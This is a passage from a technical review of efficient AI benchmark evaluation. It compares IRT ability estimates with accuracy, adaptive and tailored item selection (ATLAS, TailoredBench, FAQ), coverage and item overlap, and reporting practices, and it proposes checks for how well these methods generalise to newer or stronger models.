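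Li and colleagues explain the result in the Winogrande example by saying that the harder items were also more discriminating. The three-parameter statistical model that ATLAS uses gives less weight to a right answer on an item that looks far too hard for the AI model being tested, since the answer might be a guess. Difficulty matters directly when AI models answer different items, because half marks on a hard set imply more ability than half marks on an easy one.

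The disagreement also affects accuracy estimates. The two Winogrande models have the same actual accuracy, but they would get different scores if an evaluator converted their abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 to expected accuracy using only the item parameters.

Li and colleagues ranked more than 3,000 models by ability instead of accuracy and found that 23% moved by over ten places on GSM8K and 31% did on HellaSwag. Ten places is only about 0.3% of a ranking that long. GSM8K's item bank also allows only 1,307 different scores, so many models must tie on accuracy, and a tiny difference in ability can move one past several others. The correlation between ability and accuracy was 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag.

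Li and colleagues argue that the new order is better because it is more stable, citing their comparison of rankings from two halves of each benchmark. Outside Winogrande, though, ranking models by ability raised the correlation between the halves by only 0.002 to 0.011. It raised the correlation between MMLU's college and high-school chemistry tests much more, from 0.44 to 0.90.

Stable rankings are useful when models answer different questions, since a model's rank shouldn't depend on which items it happens to get. But stability doesn't show that ability is the right thing to measure. IRT gives little weight to items on which success doesn't follow the general trend. This improves the ranking if those items are faulty, but if they test a separate skill, the ranking becomes steadier partly by ignoring that skill. Hofmann and colleagues ran into this problem when a shared ability scale hid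 the decline in Amber's truthfulness.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that accuracy and IRT ability are based on different theories of capability. Accuracy treats capability as average performance on a set of equally weighted questions. IRT treats it as a hidden trait that produces the answers according to an assumed formula. They consider neither theory strictly better and warn that scores based on different theories aren't directly comparable.

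One study compared accuracy with ability estimates from item response theory (IRT) on seven open models and eight language and reasoning tasks, using several wordings of each question. The two measures generally ranked the models in the same order, but IRT separated some models that accuracy could not, and with fewer questions. One Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions.

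Jo and Wilson also tried two methods that estimate separate skills, and the second gave the models much higher social-reasoning scores than the first. Under the first method, poor results on a film-recommendation task could only lower the social-reasoning score, while under the second they could also be attributed to a lack of world knowledge. Both methods used the same answers, so the difference came from their assumptions about how skills are structured.

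The choice between accuracy and ability should therefore depend on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Accuracy is the right unit for estimating a leaderboard score or the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model can do. Ability is reasonable for comparing models on whatever the items have in common, if one scale fits them. Jo and Wilson recommend repeating the analysis under another plausible theory and explaining any differences. This takes little extra work for an adaptive test, because the evaluator can estimate both quantities from the same answers.

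### Coverage, fairness and overlap

Even a precise comparison can be misleading if the two models answered items on different skills, such as mostly physics for one and mostly biology for the other. Content balancing reduces this risk. Li and colleagues say their framework can support it, but the published ATLAS procedure selects items only by how informative they are and by chance.

ATLAS may also leave much of a benchmark unused. Li and colleagues report that the average HellaSwag item was given to 3.9% of the models tested. With 41 items per test and 5,600 in the bank, the average over all items would be 0.7%. The 3.9% probably counts only items that at least one model received. That would be about 1,060 items, or a fifth of the bank.

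TailoredBench's groups give it some protection against uneven coverage, but they are based on patterns of errors rather than topics, and they differ between target models. An evaluator who wants to compare models by subject should check how many items from each subject each model received.

An item can also be unfair to a group of models, meaning that they are less likely to get it right than other models of the same ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Suppose an item with a discrimination of 1.5 has a difficulty of 0.5 for most models but 1.5 for models from one developer. At an ability of 0.5, most models have a 50% chance of getting it right, but that developer's models have only an 18% chance. A fixed test puts all of that developer's models at the same disadvantage, but in an adaptive test the disadvantage also depends on which of them receive the item.

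*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) presents a way to find such items when a benchmark exists in several languages. For each language, the researchers take the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages and use them as anchors to link the scale to the English one. They then calculate how far each remaining item's difficulty has shifted and test whether the shift is larger than chance would explain, correcting for testing many items at once.

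An evaluator could use the same method to compare groups of models instead of languages, given enough models in each group. The method can't detect a disadvantage that affects every item equally, including the anchors, because the linking step treats it as a difference in ability.

Item overlap is the share of items that two tests have in common. In ATLAS, the average overlap between two models' tests ranged from 11.3% on HellaSwag to 23.7% on GSM8K, depending on the benchmark and the required precision. On the strictest HellaSwag tests, two models shared about five of 41 items. Two random selections of that size would share less than 1% of their items, so the adaptive tests select some items more often than others. Overlap is probably higher between models of similar ability, which is helpful because those models are the hardest to tell apart.

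The overlap can be much greater in a small question bank. On MMLU's college chemistry questions, the strictest precision setting required every available item, so the overlap was 100%. At the loosest setting, it was 42%.

Li and colleagues treat low overlap between models' test sets as an advantage because it makes items harder to memorise. But more overlap is better for comparing two models, and there is little reason to keep it low on a public benchmark. An evaluator could give every model a common block of items and choose the rest adaptively, though the common items would be less informative for some models.

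### What a report should contain

A report can list the items in a fixed subset once, but per-model tests require a separate record for every model, like the logs that Ling and colleagues call for.

| What to report | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| Items in the order given, with the exact input | Check coverage and overlap, or give another model the same test |
| Every answer and its score | Find marking errors and repeat the estimate |
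| Item parameters and the version of the response matrix | Recalculate ability without running the model again |
| Software version, starting point and stopping rule | Repeat the selection |
| Random seed | Reproduce the random choices |
| Final estimate and its standard error | Judge whether a gap between models is larger than the likely error |

ATLAS records much of this for each model, including the sequence of items, the answers, and the ability estimate and standard error after each item. Li and colleagues have also published their code and calibrated item banks.

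Reproducing a test requires the model's recorded answers as well as the seed. If a model answers one item differently on a second run, its ability estimate changes and the computer may choose different items from then on. With both, another researcher can replay the original selection even if the model has changed or is no longer available.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* provides a format in OpenEval that suits much of this information. The record for a per-model test also needs to include the order of the items and how the computer chose them.

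A TailoredBench report should replace difficulty and discrimination with the target's native source models, each item's group, and the average distance and standard count that determined the selection. It should also replace the standard error with the method's typical error on practice targets.

A report that ranks several models should also give, for each pair, the number of shared items, the estimated gap between the two models and the uncertainty of that gap. It should show pairs that the test can't separate as ties.

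Publishing a private benchmark's questions would let developers train on them. The evaluator can instead publish a coded label for each question, along with its parameters and each model's scored answers. Other researchers could then recalculate the models' abilities and check how much their test sets overlap. An independent auditor with access to the questions could check the marking and coverage.

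## Models unlike those the method learned from

Most accuracy figures for these methods come from randomly splitting one pool of models into sources and targets, so the targets are about as strong and as recent as the sources. An evaluator testing a newly released model rarely has sources that match it this closely, because developers usually release models they expect to beat earlier ones.

### Targets stronger than every source model

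Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They first split the models randomly into sources and targets, then used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The 11 methods include Anchor Points and gp-IRT, but none chooses items for a particular target, so the comparison leaves out TailoredBench and adaptive testing.

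The table gives the MAE in points of accuracy for six of the methods, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Method | Random split, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
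| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random items, weighted correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression methods use the source models' results to fit a formula that predicts a full score from the answers on the chosen items. With a random split, regression on random items cut the plain average's error by a mean of 37%. The only method that did better applied the same regression to the best of 10,000 random samples. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that careful selection matters much less than learning to predict the full score.

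On stronger targets, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Quadrupling the number of items barely reduced the error, so most of it was bias rather than chance. No source model scored in the range the regression had to predict, and this type of regression also pulls predictions towards the sources' average.

gp-IRT lost much less accuracy. A likely reason is that an IRT model can place a target's ability above every source model's and still calculate its chance of success on each item. Only the weighted correction, explained below, had a lower average error than the plain average on stronger targets. It did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though the gain was modest.

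This test is harsher than most real evaluations, because an evaluator wouldn't discard the better half of the available models, and a new release is often only slightly stronger than the best of them. Results on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, suggest that the size of the gap between source and target models matters. When every source model scored below 80%, regression still worked for targets similar to the sources but did much worse for targets stronger than the sources.

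A target can also be unusual without being stronger. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured how similar each target was to each source model and averaged the results:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that each get 80% of the items right would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Almost every method tended to make larger errors on less similar targets, but the plain average did not.

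For stronger targets, a plain average with twice as many items beat every other method, with an error of 3.1 points on 100 random items compared with 4.0 for the best method on 50. The paper also states that this holds when sources and targets are alike, but its own averages contradict that. With a random split, 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for regression on 50.

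### Choosing items or predicting the score

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the prediction step matters, but they found more benefit in selection. The regression that improved the estimates from Anchor Points and gp-IRT uses pairs of answers as well as single ones, since knowing that a model got two particular items right may be more informative than the two results taken separately. When they added their own selection method, the error fell further, and the combination beat both of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's regression baselines.

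The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether selection adds anything worthwhile once the prediction is good. Bowyer and colleagues' answer applies when there are enough source models. With 30 or 50 of them, their method did best, but it did poorly with very few.

This strengthens the suspicion that much of TailoredBench's accuracy comes from its prediction step rather than from its choice of items for each model. That step helps most when the target model resembles the source models, and it can do the most harm when the target differs from them. Choosing better items won't correct the errors of a formula that has to predict scores outside the range it learned from.

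### Tailored methods on unfamiliar models

TailoredBench should work on an unusual target model as long as some source model shares its pattern of errors. When Yuan and colleagues tested it on Llama models, with no Llama models among the sources, Kendall's tau fell from 0.704 to 0.634, which means the method ordered about 82% of model pairs correctly instead of about 85%. The MAE rose from 2.2 to 3.1 points.

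That experiment tests a model from an unfamiliar family, but it doesn't test one stronger than all the sources. The scaling correction suggests what would happen with such a model. With the native averages from the earlier example, 0.8 on a tested item and 0.5 on an untested one, the estimate for the untested item would be 0.65 for a target that gets every item right, which is too low. If the averages are swapped, the estimate is 1.45, which is too high.

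These errors partly cancel across a benchmark, so TailoredBench may lose less accuracy than regression. But they won't cancel if the tested items tend to be easier for the native source models than the items they represent. A very strong target may also get all ten G-set items right, and then the probe can't distinguish between the source models that did the same.

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on unfamiliar models in two ways, using only ARC. They first removed all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which have a distinctive architecture, and calibrated the items on the other 3,296. They then calibrated the items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The results below are for the strictest stopping rule.

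| Target models | Ability MAE | Accuracy MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.084 | 3.2 |
| Mixtral family | 0.091 | 4.4 |
| Later releases | 0.126 | 4.4 |

The accuracy error rose by more than a third in both tests, which is enough to matter in practice, although Li and colleagues describe the calibration as reasonably transferable. In their main experiment, a random sample of 100 items had an error of 2.9 points on ARC. A random sample doesn't depend on the age of the source models, so it would probably have been more accurate than ATLAS on the later releases, although ATLAS used somewhat fewer items.

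The ability error for Mixtral hardly changed, while the accuracy error grew. An evaluator who looked only at ability would have missed the problem.

An agent's scaffold can change as well as its language model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It finds that predictions of the full score get worse for new scaffolds and later agents, while predicted rankings remain stable. This would happen if a shift lowered every agent's estimate by about the same amount. The paper recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

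A ranking can depend on the scaffold even when the estimate of that ranking is stable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, with a wide margin of error. A short test could therefore rank agents correctly and still give the wrong impression of the language models inside them.

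*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) compares results on SWE-bench Verified across scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. Bulut also predicted the scores of 36 runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared before, but never together. The predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, about the same as using the mean of the model's other runs. An evaluator can use such a prediction to choose the first few tasks, but still needs to test the new combination.

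### Few models and many items

Adaptive tests have a particular problem with items that no source model has solved. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that Fluid Benchmarking can't distinguish between these items, because an item just beyond the best source model has the same record as one far beyond it. The statistical method has to give both roughly the same difficulty, based on its starting assumptions.

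In Bulut's data, 27 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks were unsolved in all 166 runs. The proportion could be much larger on a new and very hard benchmark. Unsolved tasks are the most likely to separate a new leading model from its predecessors, but an adaptive test has no good basis for choosing among them.

A different failure occurs when every source model above a certain ability gets an item right and every one below gets it wrong. A steeper curve always fits those responses better, so the estimate of discrimination has no finite best value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that this is more likely with few test takers. Without a penalty on extreme values, the selection algorithm would rate the item as extremely informative and choose it often.

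Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined these problems more systematically in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* IRT software was designed for human exams, which usually have many test takers and relatively few items. AI benchmarks usually have relatively few models and many items, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. The researchers simulated response matrices using item properties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, so they knew the true item properties and abilities.

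The comparison covered 18,000 conditions, with three kinds of IRT model and four estimation methods. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers were too few to estimate item properties well.

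Other results look more encouraging, at least for difficulty. In Bulut's own simulations, with roughly 27 or 54 runs per leaderboard, estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Those simulations generated the answers from the same simple IRT model they used for estimation, in which every task has the same discrimination. Estimating discrimination and guessing levels too would require more data.

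*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulties estimated from 12 models hardly changed when the researchers left out any one of them, with an average correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark they checked. But each new estimate still used 11 of the same 12 models, so a large change would have been surprising. The check can reveal dependence on a single odd model, but not a weakness that all 12 share.

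The same caution applies to much larger sets of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 leaderboard models at random into two groups of 500 and calibrated the items separately on each. The two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.992, so they depended very little on which models were sampled from this pool. However, the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of base family and size, and a random split puts similar models in both groups. Item difficulties could still differ for a new family.

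Patchy records are another risk. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that IRT did badly when each model had answered only a few questions per task. With eight answers per model on each of 18 HELM tasks, IRT had an MAE of 0.343 on the score scale, compared with 0.092 for the plain average. On a second set of 16 tasks, the MAEs were 0.139 for IRT and 0.081 for the plain average. An evaluator who fills the matrix with short tests of earlier targets could end up with this kind of data.

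### Standard errors when items are related

Even with the right difficulties, an ability estimate can look too precise if the items aren't locally independent. For *n* equally informative items, the usual variance should be multiplied by:

1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the average correlation between two items' results after accounting for ability. Suppose a 40-item test has eight reading passages with five questions each, and results on the same passage correlate at 0.3. Each question is then correlated with four others and uncorrelated with the remaining 35, so the true variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2 times the usual figure. The usual standard error is therefore about a third too small, and a 95% interval would contain the true ability only about 81% of the time.

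Weak correlations across the whole test can do similar harm. If every pair of items has a correlation of only 0.02, the variance for 40 items is 1.78 times what it would be if the items were independent. However many items the evaluator adds, the test can never be more precise than one with 50 independent items. A test that stops at a chosen standard error would stop too early and overstate its precision.

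Random selection avoids this problem if the goal is to estimate the score on a fixed benchmark. When the evaluator draws individual items at random, the uncertainty comes from the draw, so the usual standard error of the average is valid even if some items are near-duplicates. However, the error is larger than a good prediction could achieve.

### Combining predictions with a random draw

An evaluator can use predictions and still keep this protection. The method is to predict every item's result from the source models, draw some items at random, and use the target's answers on them to correct the predictions:

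estimate = average prediction for all *N* items + average of (result − prediction) / (*N* × *q*) over the drawn items

The value *q* is the chance of drawing that item on a given draw. Dividing by *q* is called inverse-probability weighting. If one item is half as likely to be drawn as another, its correction counts twice as much when it is drawn.

In an invented benchmark of four items, the source models' results suggest that the target will score 60%, but its true score is 75%. The evaluator draws one item and is more likely to choose one of the two harder ones.

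| Item | Prediction | Chance of drawing it | Target's result | Estimate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 110% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 27% |

If the draw is item 3, the estimate is 0.6 + (1 − 0.4) / (4 × 0.3) = 1.10, or 110%. A single draw gives a poor estimate, which can even exceed 100%. But the average over all possible draws, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.3 × 27, which is 75% apart from rounding. Without the weights, the average result would be 70%, because the harder items come up more often.

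The average would still be 75% even if the predictions were much worse. Better predictions only reduce the spread of the estimates. In this example, the standard deviation of one draw is 33 points, and it would be 52 if the evaluator set all the predictions to zero.

If every item is equally likely to be drawn, the corrected estimate is the average prediction across all items plus the average amount by which the target's score exceeds its prediction on the drawn items. Suppose weaker source models give a predicted score of 60%, and the target scores 80% on 50 random items where the average prediction was 62%. The corrected estimate is 60 + (80 − 62), or 78%.

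This method, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), is the weighted correction in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's comparison. With 50 items, its error was 30% lower than the plain average's in the random split and 13% lower for stronger target models. To match those reductions, the plain average would need about twice as many random items in the first case and about 30% more in the second. For very unusual target models, the correction still works on average, but the predictions contribute little.

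The method requires every item to have a known chance of selection above zero. Ordinary CAT breaks this rule because it always takes the most informative item. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items, so every other item has no chance of selection. TailoredBench starts its clustering from random items, but the chance that it selects a particular item is unknown.

An evaluator could repair an adaptive test by drawing an item uniformly from the whole benchmark 5% of the time, but some corrections could then become very large. An item that can be drawn only in this way has a chance of 0.05 / *N*, so its correction is multiplied by 20. In a 40-item test, one such item with a prediction of 0.5 would move the estimate by 25 points. The correction therefore works better when the selection mildly favours some items than when it concentrates on a few.

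### Factorized Active Querying

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, built an adaptive test around this correction. Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) works as follows:

1. The computer uses the source models' results to learn a short list of numbers for each model and each item. To predict a result, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products and converts the sum to a probability.
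2. It gives the target a starting list based on the average of the source models' lists.
3. It gives every item a chance of selection. Early in the test, it favours items that should reveal most about the target's list. Later, it favours items whose results are hardest to predict. By default, it spreads 5% of the probability evenly over the whole benchmark.
4. It draws an item, records the result and calculates a corrected estimate of the full score.
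5. It updates the target's list and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.
6. It averages the estimates and calculates a confidence interval.

Each prediction uses only earlier answers, which makes the final average unbiased for any number of draws. The version in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's comparison fits its predictions to the same answers it uses for the correction, so its average isn't guaranteed to be unbiased in small samples.

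Under some technical conditions, FAQ's confidence interval is valid in large samples even when the predictions are wrong. "Valid" means that if the evaluator repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score on the benchmark. A target model unlike the source models gets a wider but still valid interval.

Wu and colleagues tested this with about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the older half by release date as sources and the newer half as targets. They ran the test on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, and separately on a set of about 9,500 questions from five benchmarks. Coverage was close to 95% at every test size, and less than one percentage point off at the smallest. At the one test size where they examined models individually, coverage didn't change systematically with release date or accuracy.

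In both sets, FAQ matched the precision of uniform random sampling with a fifth to a quarter as many questions. With 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions, for instance, its intervals were as narrow as those from about 7,500 chosen at random. Its advantage over the best competing method with a similar guarantee was smaller, at 1.8 to 2.4 times. The researchers chose that method after seeing the results, which made the comparison less favorable to FAQ.

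The fivefold figure may overstate the saving. Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling divides the number of right answers by the planned number of questions, even though the actual number varies by chance. For a model with 40% accuracy, an ordinary average would reach the same precision with about 40% fewer questions. If they used their formula's variance as the baseline, the fivefold saving would shrink to about threefold against an ordinary average. The comparison with the best rival method is probably a better guide.

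FAQ also uses larger tests than TailoredBench. Its smallest tests used 2.5% of the questions, or about 240 to 300. The guarantee for its interval depends on a large sample, so there is little reason to expect 95% coverage with 30 questions. The current version handles only right-or-wrong results and picks one question at a time, so, like CAT, it must wait for each answer before choosing the next question.

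FAQ still clearly beat its rivals when the researchers kept only 12% to 42% of the source results. When they kept 0.1%, its advantage was slight and disappeared in the largest tests. For a benchmark with no earlier results, they estimated each question's numbers by comparing its text with that of MMLU-Pro questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this saved at most about a quarter of the questions that uniform sampling needed.

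### Checks an evaluator can run

The most useful check needs no new model runs. The evaluator sorts the source models by release date, sets aside the newest fifth and calibrates the method on the rest. The evaluator then tests the method on the newest models, using their recorded answers. Repeating this check with a random fifth shows how much of the error comes from the change in models. Setting aside the strongest models, or all the models from one developer, tests other kinds of change.

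The evaluator should look at the direction of the errors as well as their average size. If the estimates for nearly all the newest models are too low, the method will probably underrate the next one too. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. Bulut reports a correlation of 0.98 between abilities estimated from 25 adaptive tasks and from all 500, but it would be just as high if every 25-task estimate were too low by the same amount.

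For IRT-based methods, Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating answers from the fitted model, as Bulut did. The evaluator treats the estimated difficulties and abilities as true, uses them to generate a response matrix of the same size as the original, and estimates them again from that matrix. If the new estimates differ greatly from the first, there are too few source models to support the method. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are enough, because the simulated answers follow the IRT formula perfectly, unlike real ones.

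After each live tailored test, the evaluator can audit the predictions by running the target on a random sample of untested items and comparing the results. Suppose the predictions for 50 sampled items average 76% and the target gets 66% right. If individual errors have a standard deviation of about 0.4, the standard error of the 10-point gap is 5.7 points. A gap of this size justifies more testing but does not prove that the method has failed.

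Small biases are harder to find. Detecting a five-point bias 80% of the time would take about 500 audit answers. Ten target models with 50 answers each could supply these, if the bias is similar for all ten and each model gets a separate draw. Even when the method passes, the evaluator can use the audit answers to correct the final estimate by adding the average gap to the predictions for the untested items.

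The last check is a comparison with random sampling that uses the same total number of items. A test with 30 tailored items and 50 audit items should be compared with 80 random items, not 30. Bulut's software includes a function that replays an adaptive test on recorded results and compares it with random sets of the same length. Those recorded results were also used to estimate the task difficulties, so the evaluator should first refit the difficulties without the newest runs. The comparison should include both the plain average and the weighted correction, and it should report the largest error and the average error for each, in points of accuracy.
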